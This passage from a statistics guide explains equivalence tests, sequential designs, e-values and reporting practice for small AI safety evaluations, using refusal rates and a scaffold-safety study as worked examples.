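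Hoenig and Heisey make a similar objection to ruling out an effect because a test had high power to detect it but gave a non-significant result. In their example, the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, just short of significance. The test had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, yet the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01 and so includes that effect. The minimum detectable effect has the same limitation, because it describes only what the design could detect. The confidence interval shows which effects are compatible with the data.

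Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that researchers treat power calculations as always desirable before a study but suspect afterwards. Timing alone does not make a calculation suspect. Gelman and Carlin recommend design calculations after a study as well as before, but they take the effect size from outside evidence rather than from the result being interpreted.

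### Showing that a safeguard does no harm

To claim that the instruction doesn't cause needless refusals, the team needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin in either direction, whereas the usual null hypothesis is no change. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), rejects this hypothesis at an alpha of 0.05 if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses an alpha of 0.05.

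If the firm cares only about an increase in refusals, it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks one side of the margin. The instruction passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the largest increase the firm will accept.

Suppose the agent refuses 30% of the time in both conditions and the margin is 5 points. For 80% power, each of the two one-sided tests can fail at most 10% of the time, so the relevant z values are 1.645 and 1.282. The number of trials per condition is

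n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,440.

| Margin | Equivalence, trials per condition | Non-inferiority, trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,440 | 1,039 |
| 10 | 360 | 260 |
| 20 | 90 | 65 |

At $50 a run, the equivalence test with a 5-point margin would cost $144,000. These figures also assume that the instruction changes nothing. If it raises refusals by 2 points, still within the margin, the non-inferiority test needs about 2,900 trials per condition instead of 1,039. With 50 trials per condition, the invented study could reliably show only that the refusal rate changes by less than about 27 points. Small evaluations therefore usually can't support claims that a safeguard has no side effects, and teams that run them should report the interval instead.

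### Equivalence tests on 60,000 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows what such a claim requires. It tested whether models become less safe inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Six models each answered 2,617 benchmark questions, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 records. The preregistration set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points.

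| Scaffold | Change in safe answers | 95% interval | Holm-adjusted p | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons in steps and can use tools) | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.017 | yes |
| Multi-agent (a critic reviews the answer) | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | 0.017 | yes |
| Map-reduce (splits the question into parts) | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | below 0.001 | no |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each have an effect that is statistically significant but equivalent to zero within the margin, because the study was large enough to detect a drop and to show that it was small. Both 90% intervals extend below −1, so neither effect would have counted as equivalent to zero with a margin of 1 point. Gringras fixed the margin in advance, so he could not choose a convenient one after seeing the results. A change within the margin can still matter at scale. The drop with ReAct amounts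 to one extra unsafe answer in every 133 queries, or about 7,500 in a million.

Despite the pooled equivalence, only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single benchmark were equivalent within 2 points. Individual models varied much more. On questions that test whether a model merely agrees with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The minimum detectable effect for one model on one benchmark, with 500 questions and a safe rate of 90%, was 5.8 points, so a comparison of that size could not reliably establish equivalence within 2 points.

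A large sample also doesn't protect against faults in the procedure. Gringras found that the questions originally registered as the test of agreement with users didn't measure a safety property, so he replaced them. He excluded 2,000 records because the provider had served the wrong version of Gemini. In an evaluation of other scaffolds, an error in the code that extracted answers created a false gap of 48 points. He discovered this by reading the raw answers alongside their scores.

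*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier forum post about the same study, reported that open-ended questions gave a safe rate 16.2 points higher than multiple-choice versions on a test of social bias. The revised paper puts the difference at 4.8 points, a change several times larger than the equivalence margin.

### Looking at the results early

When runs are expensive, a team may check its results as they arrive and stop once they are significant. Suppose it tests the instruction after every 10 trials per condition, up to 50, at an alpha of 0.05 each time. If the instruction does nothing, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the five tests is significant. The chance would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each one includes the data from the earlier ones. With ten tests the chance rises to about 19%, and with unlimited tests a false positive becomes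 certain. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the effect, because the team stops when the estimate happens to be high.

Repeated looks at the data inflate the false-positive rate. Group-sequential designs prevent this by fixing the looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each than a single test would. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and loosens at later looks. With five equally spaced looks, both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

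| Look | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

To detect a fall from 50% to 25% with 80% power, a study that tests once, at the end, needs 55 trials per condition. Pocock's design needs up to 68 and O'Brien and Fleming's up to 57, but both often stop earlier when the effect is real. Five looks are too many for a small evaluation. With ten trials per condition, even ten unsafe actions in one condition and none in the other gives p = 0.00001 under Fisher's test, so no result could pass O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold. Two looks would be more sensible, with thresholds of about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end.

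If the team tests five interventions, the simplest approach is to plan the looks at the data for each intervention so that its overall alpha is 0.01. Stopping a test early because the intervention looks useless never raises the false-positive rate, but it reduces power.

E-values let a team check its results after every trial. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The stake starts at 1, and the bet is fair or unfavourable if that hypothesis is true, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

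For example, the team could run trials in pairs, one control and one with the instruction, and ignore every pair in which both have the same outcome. If the instruction does nothing, the control is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in each remaining pair. The team multiplies its total by 1.5 when the control was unsafe and by 0.5 when it was safe. The two multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. Eight wins in a row would raise the total from 1 to 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, and the team could stop and report a significant result.

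This freedom requires more trials. For a fall from 50% to 25%, the e-value has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within roughly 70 pairs, while an ordinary one-sided test needs about 44 trials per condition for the same power. One divided by the e-value is a valid p-value, so the team can still apply Holm's method. With five interventions, the largest e-value would have to reach 100 before any result counted as significant.

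### When pilot trials can stay in the final analysis

Keeping pilot trials in the final analysis saves $50 per trial. The team can do this if it decided to before seeing the results and changed nothing afterwards, including the scenario, the prompts and the grader. If it tested for an effect in the pilot, that test counts as one of the looks in a group-sequential design. If it used the pilot to choose the most promising interventions, an ordinary final test should use only new trials.

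The decision to include pilot data in the final sample must not depend on the pilot's results. Suppose the final sample will have 50 trials per condition, and the team includes its 20 pilot trials per condition only if they favour the instruction. The chance of wrongly concluding that a useless instruction helps rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%. If the team instead repeats the pilot until it finds a significant benefit, then adds 30 trials per condition to that last pilot, the chance is about 27%.

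The statistics blog Data Colada calculates that researchers who drop every pilot with a p-value above 0.05 also need about 50% more participants on average to get one successful study, because they discard so many pilots.

E-values are more flexible here too. A team that continues because its pilot looked good can still multiply the pilot's e-value by the main study's, as long as it fixed each bet before seeing its outcome and counts every pilot it ran.

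### What to report

A report of a pilot or small evaluation should give readers enough to redo the analysis. It should include:

- every condition the team ran, including abandoned ones and earlier pilots, with any changes made between them;
- the number of scenarios, the number of trials per scenario and condition, and how many runs failed;
- raw counts, such as 5 unsafe trials out of 20, as well as percentages;
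- the estimated difference for each comparison, with its confidence interval;
- the family of comparisons, when the team chose it, and any early looks at the data;
- raw and adjusted p-values, with the names of the test and the correction;
- the minimum detectable effect at the corrected threshold.

For a pilot with 20 trials per condition, the entry for the instruction might read: "The model behaved unsafely in 5 of 20 trials with the instruction and 10 of 20 control trials. All trials used the same scenario. The unsafe rate fell by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 49 points to a rise of 5. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.19, the smallest of the five p-values, which rises to 0.95 after Holm adjustment. The minimum detectable drop from a control rate of 50% was about 43 points."
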